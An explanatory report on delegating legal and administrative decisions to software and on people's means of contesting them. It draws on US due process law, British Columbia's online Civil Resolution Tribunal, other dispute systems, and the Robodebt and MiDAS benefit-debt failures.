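# AI as Adjudicator: Delegated Decisions and How People Can Contest Them

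## Adjudication, delegation and the right to contest a decision

Adjudication means applying rules to the facts of a case to reach a binding decision about a person's rights, duties or benefits. A judge who sentences a defendant is adjudicating, and so is a benefits official who refuses a claim. Courts, tribunals, arbitration bodies and agencies now give parts of this work to software. Some programs apply rules that officials wrote in advance, some estimate probabilities from past cases, and some are large language models, which produce text and can write a whole ruling. Delegation here means handing some or all of a decision to such software. It raises the question of whether anyone should accept the software's output as authoritative, and the practical question of what people can do when it gets their case wrong.

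Lawyers distinguish adjudication from policymaking. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the official text of the 1946 statute on how US federal agencies must act, defines adjudication as an agency's process for formulating an order, which is a final disposition in any matter other than rule making. OpenJurist's copy of the statute defines a rule as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. For example, an agency makes a rule when it announces that workers who quit because their bus route closed had good cause, and it adjudicates when it finds that a particular worker quit for that reason.

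Advice differs from both because it binds nobody. Open Casebook's *Adjudication*, a teaching text, lists guidance and fact-gathering among the things agencies do besides issuing binding rules and orders. A chatbot that tells a worker she probably qualifies for a benefit is giving advice. The same prediction is harder to classify when it goes to the official who will rule on her claim, because the official may simply adopt it.

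### Five degrees of delegation

Take a claim for unemployment benefit. A woman has left a warehouse job. Her employer reports that she quit; she says that her manager cut her shifts to nothing and told her not to come back. If she quit without good cause, the agency must refuse her. A machine can take part in that decision to five different degrees:

1. It sorts cases. Software sends the simple claims to a fast queue and hers, with its conflicting accounts, to an investigator. An official still decides every claim.
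2. It supplies a score. The official sees a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to do something or, here, of how likely her claim is to fail, and weighs it with the rest of the file.
3. It drafts the ruling. A language model reads the file and writes out the findings, the rule, the outcome and the reasons. The official edits the draft and signs it, or throws it away.
4. It decides, subject to human sign-off. The program picks the outcome, and the official's job shrinks to approving it or stopping it.
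5. It decides alone. The program refuses the claim and sends the letter, and nobody opens the file unless she complains.

These degrees describe how a system is designed, but practice can differ. An official who signs forty drafts an hour has let the machine decide, whatever the manual requires. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. Sorting cases can also in effect decide them, since a ten-week wait in a fraud queue amounts to a refusal for someone with rent due.

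The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, sets rules for their use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The label can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision. Uses of AI to decide claims for critical federal benefits, or whether someone may keep a benefit, are presumed to be high-impact. OMB also treats as a risk a program that "silently declines to take an action", which could describe one that leaves a claim in a queue indefinitely.

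### The right to be heard and the duty to give reasons

Two old legal ideas are relevant to all five degrees. The right to be heard entitles a person to learn the case against her and have a real chance to answer it. The duty to give reasons requires the decision-maker to state what it decided and why. In the United States, both are part of due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The standard modern statement is the Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

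The case came from New York City's welfare offices. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified discussed it with the recipient and then went to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review on paper. If that official agreed too, the money stopped at once, and a full hearing came only afterwards. One of the plaintiffs, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counseling. He said he did not use drugs, and the payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint.

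The U.S. Supreme Court held that the hearing must come before benefits are cut off, because stopping them during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but recipients had to receive timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to argue in person and question adverse witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial and have played no part in the determination under review. They had to decide only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons and evidence they relied on. The majority thought a written statement could not replace a personal appearance, since many recipients could not write effectively and nobody can adjust a letter to what the reader turns out to care about. It also thought recipients could not depend on the caseworker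 to present their side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were not entitled to the money, with little hope of getting it back, and that nothing in the Constitution's text required this. The majority accepted that holding hearings before stopping payments would cost more, but answered that the state could limit the cost by holding them faster.

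*Goldberg*'s right to cross-examination is hard to apply to machines, because nobody can cross-examine a risk score. The principle behind it, which still applies well enough, is that when an official act that seriously injures someone depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it to be untrue.

Six years later the Court narrowed the reach of that ruling. Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety, a back condition and diabetes, had lost his disability benefits after a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He could have a hearing, but only after the payments stopped, and a final decision then took more than a year. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that courts should weigh three factors when they decide how much procedure the Constitution requires:

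- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that those safeguards would take.

Eldridge's case was weaker than the New York plaintiffs' on each count. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, the evidence was mostly doctors' reports, which can be assessed well on paper, and hearings on demand would have been expensive. He also already had notice, reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply in writing, which the Court found sufficient. Lawyers often treat the test as a cost-benefit analysis, though Powell gave no formula and wrote that cost alone does not control the outcome. However the factors are weighed, a person must at least get "notice of the case against him and opportunity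 to meet it".

One dispute in the case recurs in arguments about how accurate a system is. Groups supporting Eldridge said that 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed, while the government put the reversal rate at 3.3 percent. Both figures were correct. The higher one counts only people who went on to a hearing, and the lower one measures reversals at that stage as a share of all refusals. Including reversals from the earlier, quicker reconsideration stage brought the overall rate to 12.2 percent. Powell gave such figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal might reflect a fuller file rather than a mistake in the first decision.

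The second factor can help either side in a dispute over an automated decision. Powell wrote that the risk of error across cases in general, not in rare exceptions, shapes the procedure. An agency whose software errs less often than its staff can therefore argue that it owes claimants fewer safeguards. But a claimant has the stronger case under the same reasoning if she can show that the software makes the same mistake in every case like hers.

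### Legitimacy and procedural justice

A procedure can satisfy the courts and still seem like a sham to the people who go through it, so it helps to distinguish perceived legitimacy from normative legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy is whether a given audience accepts a decision-maker's right to decide, which surveys can measure. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker deserves that acceptance, which has to be argued for.

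*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that accuracy does not produce perceived legitimacy. People also ask who wrote the rules, whether they can follow the reasons, and whether they can get what Abiri calls a credible second look. His main example is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to speak but still faced a crisis over their right to govern speech. The comparison with public benefits is loose, since an unemployment agency, unlike a platform, acts under a statute, but usefulness is distinct from authority in both cases.

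Much of what we know about perceived legitimacy comes from research on procedural justice, the fairness of a process as distinct from its result. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who began this work in the 1970s, distinguished process control, a party's chance to present evidence, from decision control, a party's say over the outcome. The warehouse worker has process control if someone hears her account of what her manager told her, but like anyone who goes before a judge, she has no decision control. Later studies mostly found that process control matters more to people than decision control, and one found that only process control matters. Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair process: consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality.

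The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, tested both accounts on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: how hard the authorities tried to be fair, their honesty, their ethics, the chance people had to state their case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. How much each one mattered depended on the situation but not on the kind of person answering. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a later review Tyler co-wrote, reduces the list to voice and neutrality, which concern how an authority decides, and trust and respect, which concern how it treats people. *Utah Courts and Procedural Fairness* (2011) defines voice as the ability to take part by expressing one's viewpoint, and neutrality as a combination of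 consistent rules, unbiased decision-makers and openness about how they decide.

Everyone in the Chicago study had dealt with human authorities, and fewer than a quarter had been to court, so the study doesn't establish whether its findings extend to software, a question later experiments examined. MacCoun (2005) reviewed three decades of this research in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* and found the concern for fair process remarkably robust, but his subtitle still called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". If a courteous process makes people readier to accept a loss, it can also make them readier to accept a wrongful one, whether a human or a machine decides. High satisfaction with an automated tribunal would therefore be good evidence that people consider it legitimate but weak evidence of its normative legitimacy.

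### Contestability, recourse and explanation

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered by someone who can change it. A complaint line whose staff cannot alter the outcome lets people voice objections but does not make the decision contestable.

Recourse, which computer scientists have studied much more than contestability, means what a person could change about her own situation to get a different result. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the two by their starting assumptions. Recourse takes the decision as correct, while contestability presumes that it may be wrong. Telling the warehouse worker "Work eight more weeks and you will have earned enough to qualify" offers her recourse. If she has already worked those weeks and the agency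 lost the record, the decision is wrong and the advice does not help her.

Their formal account, adapted here to her claim, shows where a decision can go wrong. In it, x stands for the true facts about her, p(x) for the real probability that a person with those facts qualifies, and t for the threshold above which the agency pays. To fit the facts, the agency would pay her if p(x) > t. But it has only its recorded version of the facts, r, and a model's estimate of the probability, q, so it pays her if q(r) > t. If t is 0.5 and the file wrongly records that she quit, q(r) might be 0.3. Correcting the entry would then raise q(r) to 0.8, and she would win.

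Freiesleben and colleagues accept three grounds for reversing a decision. One is that the data are wrong. Another is that several equally well-supported models disagree about her, so the refusal depends on which one the agency happened to pick. The strongest is evidence the model never received, such as a text message from the manager telling her not to come back. Such evidence bears on whether she actually qualifies, beyond what the recorded facts suggest.

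An explanation of a model's output can help a person find grounds for contesting a decision, but it is rarely sufficient grounds by itself. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns from an explanation tool that asking for more money would have raised her chances of approval. This looks absurd and suggests that the model gets some cases like hers wrong, but it does not show that the model was wrong about her.

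Their framework is also deliberately limited to whether a decision-maker meets its own standards, not whether those standards are right. In adjudication, a claimant may also argue that the agency has misread the law. For example, a claimant might argue that a worker whose shifts fall to zero has not "quit" in the statute's sense, even if the file accurately records what happened.

### Where a decision can be checked

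Someone can catch an error at four points: notice and reasons, human review, a challenge after the decision, and an audit of the whole system. The claimant receives notice and reasons in a letter explaining what the agency decided and why. Without it, she may not know there is anything to contest. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that people cannot meaningfully contest government action unless they can both understand the reasons for it and identify the official or institution responsible. Software can obscure both when the agency blames the vendor and the vendor blames the agency's data.

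In human review, a person checks the machine's output before the decision takes effect. Once it has taken effect, the decision can be challenged by appeal or judicial review. In an appeal, another body reconsiders the facts, the law or both. Judicial review is narrower, because the court decides whether the decision was lawful and fairly made, usually without making it again. In Eldridge's case, reviewers at each stage inside the system considered his claim afresh. A federal court, however, had to accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, so a claimant who held back her best evidence until then would probably be too late.

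An audit examines the whole system. If a program misreads the codes that one large employer uses for layoffs, it may reject claims from hundreds of people, each of whom sees only their own letter. Most will not appeal, and those who do may win one at a time without anyone finding the cause. An auditor can find it by comparing outcomes across claims.

OMB's minimum practices for high-impact federal uses of AI cover only some of these checks. Agencies must test a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and ensure suitable human oversight. They must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and may use an existing appeals process. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing for a particular system. The practices do not require agencies to give affected people notice or reasons, and they do not address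 judicial review.

### The scale of federal use

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to the OMB inventory that Caputo cites. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that the total doubled from 1,757 the year before, and that about half of the 2025 uses had reached a pilot or full deployment. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69 percent, which implies a higher total for 2024, and attributes part of the rise to clearer reporting instructions.

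The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses, 447 (Government Executive, 2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most high-impact uses, 215, according to Global Government Forum. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals as well as benefit programs, so a good share of the 445 probably concerns medicine rather than claims. The Social Security Administration listed far fewer uses, but 17 of them, just over half, support services and benefits processing.

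The definition of high-impact also changed between the two years. The earlier rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome; the current rules cover AI only when it is a principal basis for the outcome. Brookings matched entries across the years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Systems that sort cases or supply one score among several can avoid the safeguards this way. Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. When a field is blank, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency ran the test or offers an appeal.

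The count has large gaps. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to itemize many uses of ordinary commercial software unless they are high-impact. The count also excludes state agencies, which decide unemployment claims, and programs that only follow rules written by people, which OMB does not define as AI. A federal program that automatically refuses everyone whose recorded earnings exceed a fixed limit and mails the letters therefore need not appear in the inventory, even though no person takes part in the decisions.

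## Online dispute resolution tribunals

Online dispute resolution means settling disputes through a web-based process, with or without AI. Companies built the first large systems to settle disputes between buyers and sellers, and governments later borrowed from them. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal. Software guides people through much of its process, but a person makes the binding decisions.

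British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes, some vehicle accident claims, and claims about intimate images shared without consent. *The Case of British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), a case study from the Dutch justice institute HiiL, traces the tribunal to condominium owners who found the province's Supreme Court too slow, costly and complicated for minor disputes. The tribunal's designers partly modelled it on the dispute systems of eBay and PayPal. The study is an insider's account, since Shannon Salter, who wrote it, chaired the tribunal until early 2022.

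### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a woman sells a canoe for $3,000 and the buyer never pays. She has to begin with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous online questionnaire. The Legal Education Foundation tried an early version with a similar claim. The questions covered whether the user was the buyer or the seller, what had gone wrong, and whether the sale was of goods or services. The program provided legal information along the way and then produced a letter requesting payment. One question was whether the buyer had started bankruptcy proceedings. A seller would rarely know this, and she might misread the question as being about whether the buyer was trying to bankrupt her.

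If the letter doesn't work, the program carries her answers over into an application. She pays a fee, which HiiL put at $125 in 2022, with another $100 if the case needs a ruling. People with low incomes can ask for a waiver. Under the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Standard Rules* (2026), the buyer has 14 days to respond after he receives notice of the claim, or 30 if he receives it outside the province. If he doesn't respond, a tribunal member can assume he is liable and order him to pay the full debt. He then has 28 days to ask the tribunal to cancel that decision. The member will consider whether he ignored the claim deliberately, how quickly he acted, and whether he has a defence that is at least worth investigating.

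If he does respond, the two can negotiate directly through the tribunal's online portal. If that fails, a tribunal case manager steps in. The case manager can vet their messages, speak privately with each party, and direct them to hand over evidence. Settlement talks generally stay confidential, so the buyer cannot show the tribunal member her offer to accept $2,000. If the two settle, a member can turn the terms into an enforceable order.

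Otherwise the case goes to a tribunal member for a ruling, usually after one side has paid the decision fee. The seller has 14 days to submit her evidence and arguments, the buyer has 14 days to answer, and the seller then has 14 days to reply. Both must disclose relevant evidence even when it hurts their own case. The chair then assigns a member, and the parties learn the member's name. The member usually decides on the written material alone, but can hold a hearing by phone or video if, for example, someone cannot take part effectively in writing or the case turns on who is telling the truth.

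The tribunal must publish its final decisions online, except in intimate-image cases. Under the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Access to Information and Privacy Policy* (2026), published decisions usually name the parties, though a member may remove the names of children and others who need protection. The seller can therefore look up how members treated earlier disputes over unpaid goods. The published decisions do not include defaults or settlements.

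If the seller wins, her order is enforceable like a court order, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* page, but the tribunal does not collect the money. She has to take the order to a court registry herself, and users often complain about this.

*I Want To Dispute A Civil Resolution Tribunal Decision* (2023), a guide for clients by the law firm Pushor Mitchell, explains that the loser can ask the province's Supreme Court for judicial review, but not for a re-hearing. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* counts 33 applications for judicial review in a year with 1,598 final decisions. That may mean that most losers accept the result, or that few people will go to the Supreme Court for a $3,000 claim. Challengers sometimes need more than one attempt. In one case, the tribunal ruled that an inflatable hot tub counted as "patio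 furniture" under a condominium's bylaws. The Supreme Court upheld the decision, but the Court of Appeal reversed it.

### What the software does and who decides

The Solution Explorer is a decision tree. People wrote its questions and decided where each answer leads, and the Legal Education Foundation described it as involving no AI. It gives users advice and directs them to the right form, while other software saves their progress and delivers messages. Staff screen applications and try to broker settlements, and tribunal members make the rulings, including default decisions.

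The Civil Resolution Tribunal's current rules on arguments, evidence and costs mention AI only to restrict what the parties file. *New CRT Rules Effective February 1, 2026* (2026) explains that participants may no longer cite cases or legislation that do not exist, or submit fake evidence, including evidence that an AI tool created or altered. Anyone who does so may have to pay the other side's legal expenses or compensate them for their time. CTV News' *Court rulings referenced in B.C. condo dispute were AI generated* describes an earlier case in which a couple cited ten court decisions in a dispute over alterations to their condo. They said the decisions came from a conversation with the chatbot Copilot, and the tribunal member found that nine of the ten did not exist.

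No published rule gives AI a part in the decision itself. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?* tells parties that members base their decisions on the law, the evidence and the arguments. But the decision-making duties in the tribunal's *Code of Conduct for Tribunal Members* (2025) do not mention AI, so they neither permit nor forbid a member to draft with a language model. Other Canadian tribunals are more explicit. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal states in its *Practice Direction* that its members do not use AI to write decisions or analyze evidence, and the Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal promises parties a decision made by a human in its *Practice Note re AI*. The Civil Resolution Tribunal could easily add a similar statement if its members already work this way.

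AI rules for parties may be spreading faster than rules for tribunals' own use, or they may only be better counted. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that 82 of the 249 had AI rules or guidance for parties, and that six, including the Civil Resolution Tribunal, banned some uses.

### Caseload, cost and delay

The tribunal received 8,806 applications in the year to March 2025, 13 percent more than the year before, and closed 6,928 disputes. The average dispute cost $2,109 to resolve, and users' fees covered about 4 percent of the tribunal's spending.

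In its early years the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) was fast, with a median time of 57 days for a small claim, according to HiiL. By 2024/25 the median was 198 days, and the average across all disputes had reached 277, up from 150 two years earlier. Settlements pull these figures down, so people who need a ruling tend to wait longer. In *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do*, the current chair, Shelley Lopez, writes that parties wait about six months for a tribunal member after they have filed everything, and that a small claim can take about two years from application to final decision. She blames funding that has not kept pace with a 66 percent rise in new claims since 2022. The backlog is still growing, and the tribunal's monthly figures for July 2026 add up to 9,874 open disputes, compared with 8,044 in March 2025.

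Most people never get as far as a ruling. From its launch to March 2026 the tribunal closed 50,332 disputes, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *About the CRT*:

| How the dispute ended | Disputes | Share of closed disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or settled | 22,687 | 45% |
| Final decision by a member | 11,957 | 24% |
| Default decision | 11,357 | 23% |
| Other | 4,331 | 9% |

Counting withdrawals and settlements together may overstate how often parties reach agreement. In July 2026, applicants withdrew 232 small claims, and only 22 closed by formal agreement. Many of the people who withdrew had probably settled privately, as the tribunal suggests, but some may have given up. The tribunal's claim that the Solution Explorer helps many people resolve disputes on their own is also uncertain. Only a quarter of sessions lead to an application, but the tool is anonymous, so nobody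 knows what happened after the rest.

### What users say, and which users say it

In the tribunal's 2021 survey, 91 percent of participants felt that it had treated them fairly throughout, and 84 percent that it had handled their dispute promptly. By 2024/25, those figures had fallen to 80 percent for fairness and 51 percent for speed, though three-quarters of participants would still recommend the tribunal. Over the last two years of that period, satisfaction with speed fell by 16 points, while the sense of fair treatment fell by only 4. People apparently distinguish a slow process from an unfair one, which fits Tyler's Chicago study, where speed was not among the seven things that shaped judgments of fairness.

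The survey is weak evidence about users as a whole, though. The tribunal sent about 11,000 invitations in 2024/25 and got 487 replies, a 4 percent response rate. Of those who answered, 71 percent had brought the claim and only 20 percent were defending one, while 94 percent mostly spoke English at home and 71 percent had a degree. The tribunal also invites people in contested cases while staff are still preparing the dispute for a ruling, so some may rate the tribunal's fairness before they know whether they have won. More recent months add little evidence, since the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for August had only 28 responses.

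### Systems with different safeguards

The buyer of the canoe loses if he doesn't respond. Every system that handles disputes in bulk needs a rule for when a party doesn't respond, and much of the difference between these systems is in who bears the risk and how easily that person can undo the outcome.

On eBay, sellers bear most of the risk. A buyer picks a complaint from a menu, such as an item that never arrived, and the seller has a few days to refund the money or respond. If they cannot agree, eBay decides under its own guarantee and can recover the refund from the seller. Colin Rule, who ran the system, said it handled about 60 million disputes a year in the early 2010s and that software resolved some 90 percent of them without staff. He also found that buyers who lost a dispute tended to use the site more afterwards, unless the dispute lasted more than six weeks. These results come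 from small purchases on a site that people could leave, so users of a tribunal with exclusive jurisdiction may not react the same way.

China's internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, handle entire cases online but keep a judge and the ordinary right of appeal to a higher court. They opened in 2017 and 2018 to hear disputes about matters such as online purchases and copyright. China's Supreme People's Court reported in 2019 that their hearings averaged 45 minutes and their cases 38 days, and that parties accepted 98 percent of first rulings without appealing. As in British Columbia, a low rate of challenge does not prove that the losers were satisfied. Beijing's animated "virtual judge" answers questions about procedure and does not decide cases. The Hangzhou court's neutrality is open to question because the e-commerce company Alibaba helped build its systems and has also been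 a party there. National rules have required the parties' consent to online proceedings since 2021.

Estonia never built the "robot judge" it became famous for. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the country's justice ministry wanted one to decide claims of up to €7,000. In 2022 the ministry denied that any such project or ambition existed and said it was looking at automating procedural steps, including in payment orders.

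Estonia's payment order is a fast procedure for undisputed debts. A creditor files an electronic form, and the court sends the debtor a proposal to pay without first examining whether the debt is real. The debtor normally has 15 days to object and need not give reasons. An objection ends the fast procedure, and the creditor must then prove the claim in ordinary proceedings or drop it. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an enforceable order. The procedure seems to be a good candidate for automation because the software would mostly check forms and deadlines. The debtor can bring in a judge with one short message, but this safeguard protects only debtors who receive and understand the proposal.

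When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the European Union's Digital Services Act lets the user take the dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of case. The user can still sue. The service is free or costs a nominal fee, and a user who loses does not normally have to cover the platform's costs. The body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the decision is not binding, so the platform can refuse to restore the post.

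The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, reported that more than three-quarters of some 1,500 decisions in its first months went against the platform. But that total includes default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when a platform fails to supply the disputed content. A default does not show that the platform's decision was wrong. Neither rate measures how often platforms err overall, since both cover only the disputes that users brought.

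The systems give users quite different things:

| System | Choice of forum | Cost of objecting | Who decides | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Almost none | Free to respond online; review means going to court | A named member | Yes, in most contested cases |
| eBay | Users can still go to court | Free | Software or unnamed staff | No |
| China's internet courts | Parties must consent to the online process | Court fees for an appeal | A named judge | For some judgments |
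| Estonia's payment order | The creditor chooses it; the debtor can end it | Free, without reasons | A court official | No reasoned ruling on the debt |
| EU dispute bodies | User picks a certified body or sues | Free or nominal | The body's reviewers | Mostly summary figures |

British Columbia's strengths are that it names the decision-maker and publishes reasons, so a losing party can see who decided the case and compare the ruling with earlier ones. Its weakness is that decisions are hard to get reviewed. The Estonian debtor can get a judge by sending a form, whereas the canoe buyer has to petition the Supreme Court after losing a contested case. This comparison slightly favors Estonia, because the debtor has not yet had a hearing and the canoe buyer has.

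### People whom an online process can exclude

The main objection to a mandatory online tribunal is that some people cannot use one. They may have no reliable internet connection, read poorly, speak little English or have a disability that makes forms difficult. They also cannot easily take their dispute elsewhere. HiiL notes that people can ask a court to exempt them from the tribunal's process, but that this almost never happens.

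The tribunal replies that people can also use mail, email, phone or video, or visit one of 65 government service offices. It provides free telephone interpretation, lets people bring helpers, and tests new tools with advocates for those who face the most barriers. Over 99 percent of participants in 2024/25 chose the online services. The rules allow an oral hearing when language, disability or technology prevents someone from taking part fully online or in writing.

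These are real accommodations, and ordinary courthouses also exclude people, such as those who cannot take a day off work. But the 99 percent figure counts only people who took part. Someone who never understood the notice appears in the statistics as a default. Defaults and findings of non-compliance fell from 39 percent of closed small claims in 2018/19 to 22 percent in 2024/25, which suggests that the tribunal's efforts to reach respondents helped. In July 2026 they made up 190 of 548, or 35 percent, though one month may be unusual. These totals do not show how many respondents were shut out and how many owed the money and saw no point in replying. In 2024/25 the tribunal ruled on 83 requests to cancel default and non-compliance decisions and approved 73, generally because the respondent had never received the notice. A follow-up survey of people who defaulted, conducted by phone or in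 person and in several languages, would reveal more than another online questionnaire.

Deciding cases in writing can also disadvantage people who do take part. In 2024 the Supreme Court set aside a tribunal ruling ordering a condominium owner to undo alterations to a property. The owner said the president of the building's council had approved the alterations, but the tribunal rejected this without an oral hearing, which neither side had requested. The court sent the case back, holding that when people represent themselves, the tribunal must consider for itself whether a written process is enough to establish the truth.

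## Automated decisions about benefits

Benefit agencies spend much of their time checking whether they paid people the right amount, and several have automated these checks. Some of the worst failures of automated decision-making occurred in these systems. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, agencies wrongly concluded that tens or hundreds of thousands of people owed them money and started collecting it.

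### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 through Centrelink, its welfare payments service. Centrelink compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. A mismatch could mean someone had under-declared their income. Before the scheme, an officer would investigate and could ask the employer for payroll records. Staff completed about 20,000 cases a year this way. Once software took over most of the work, the department could start as many as 20,000 cases in a week.

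The calculation had a basic flaw. Under Australian law, a person's benefit is worked out separately for each fortnight, but the tax record usually gives only a total for the year, so the software divided that total by 26.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit, truthfully telling Centrelink each fortnight that she earned nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so the software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no job.

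To see what this does to her, simplify the benefit rules. Say she gets A$550 a fortnight, can earn A$100 before losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that:

- The software reduces her entitlement by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight.
- It concludes that she should have received A$100 a fortnight instead of A$550.
- Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850.

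She actually owes nothing. Centrelink could also add a 10 percent recovery fee, or another A$585.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, and it can favor a person who earned more than usual while on benefit. But people mostly claim benefits when they have little or no work, so averaging tends to move income into the fortnights when they earned least. If the employer had told the tax office when the woman worked, the software could have spread her wages over those dates only, but many employers entered the whole financial year.

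Centrelink gave people a chance to correct the figures. It asked them to go online and confirm their income or supply payslips and bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't find the records, Centrelink used the average. The law required Centrelink to establish that a debt existed and allowed it to demand records from employers, but the agency largely stopped demanding them and left recipients to disprove the debt.

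Early in 2017 the government defended the scheme by pointing out that about 20 percent of the people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing after they explained the mismatch. Ministers took this as a sign that the process worked. The figure could equally mean that a fifth of the people contacted had managed to find the paperwork, and it does not show how many of the others also owed nothing.

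### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year, and other members ruled the same way in their own cases, but Robodebt continued for more than two years after his first ruling.

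The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. Each ruling applied only to the debt in dispute. The department could have appealed Carney's rulings to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions, and from there to the Federal Court, but it chose not to. It changed or cancelled the debt of the person who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. Later recipients, and any lawyers they had, had no easy way to find out that the tribunal had already rejected the method. The government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended in 2017.

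Recipients could contest their own debts but found it much harder to contest the method used to calculate them. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but recipients did not know about this advice.

Litigation in open court ended the practice. Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, and the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to rule on. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, had already lost her tax refund to a debt she did not owe. In November 2019 the government conceded her case, and the Federal Court declared the debt unlawful. Days earlier, the department had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

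### Findings, refunds and settlements

In 2021, the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement over the unlawful debts, which it put at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, and it agreed to refund that money and cancel the outstanding debts. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money.

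A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had kept the legal problem from Cabinet and misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. It also found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions, with the rules and algorithms open to independent scrutiny.

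Lawyers for the recipients also used the commission's evidence to revive the class action, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. Shared equally among the 433,000, that would be about A$1,100 each.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's MiDAS system went further than Robodebt by automating accusations of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it compared unemployment claims with employers' wage records, sometimes spreading a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks. When it found a mismatch, it sent a questionnaire to the person's online benefits account. Many people no longer checked that account because they had gone back to work. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the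 benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest.

Fraud requires intent, and a wage record contains no evidence of it. MiDAS effectively treated silence as evidence of intent. When the state reviewed 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, it reversed 85 percent of them. The often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial review. The state also reversed 44 percent of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, although they may have handled different kinds of cases, and it was still too high for their involvement to be much of a safeguard.

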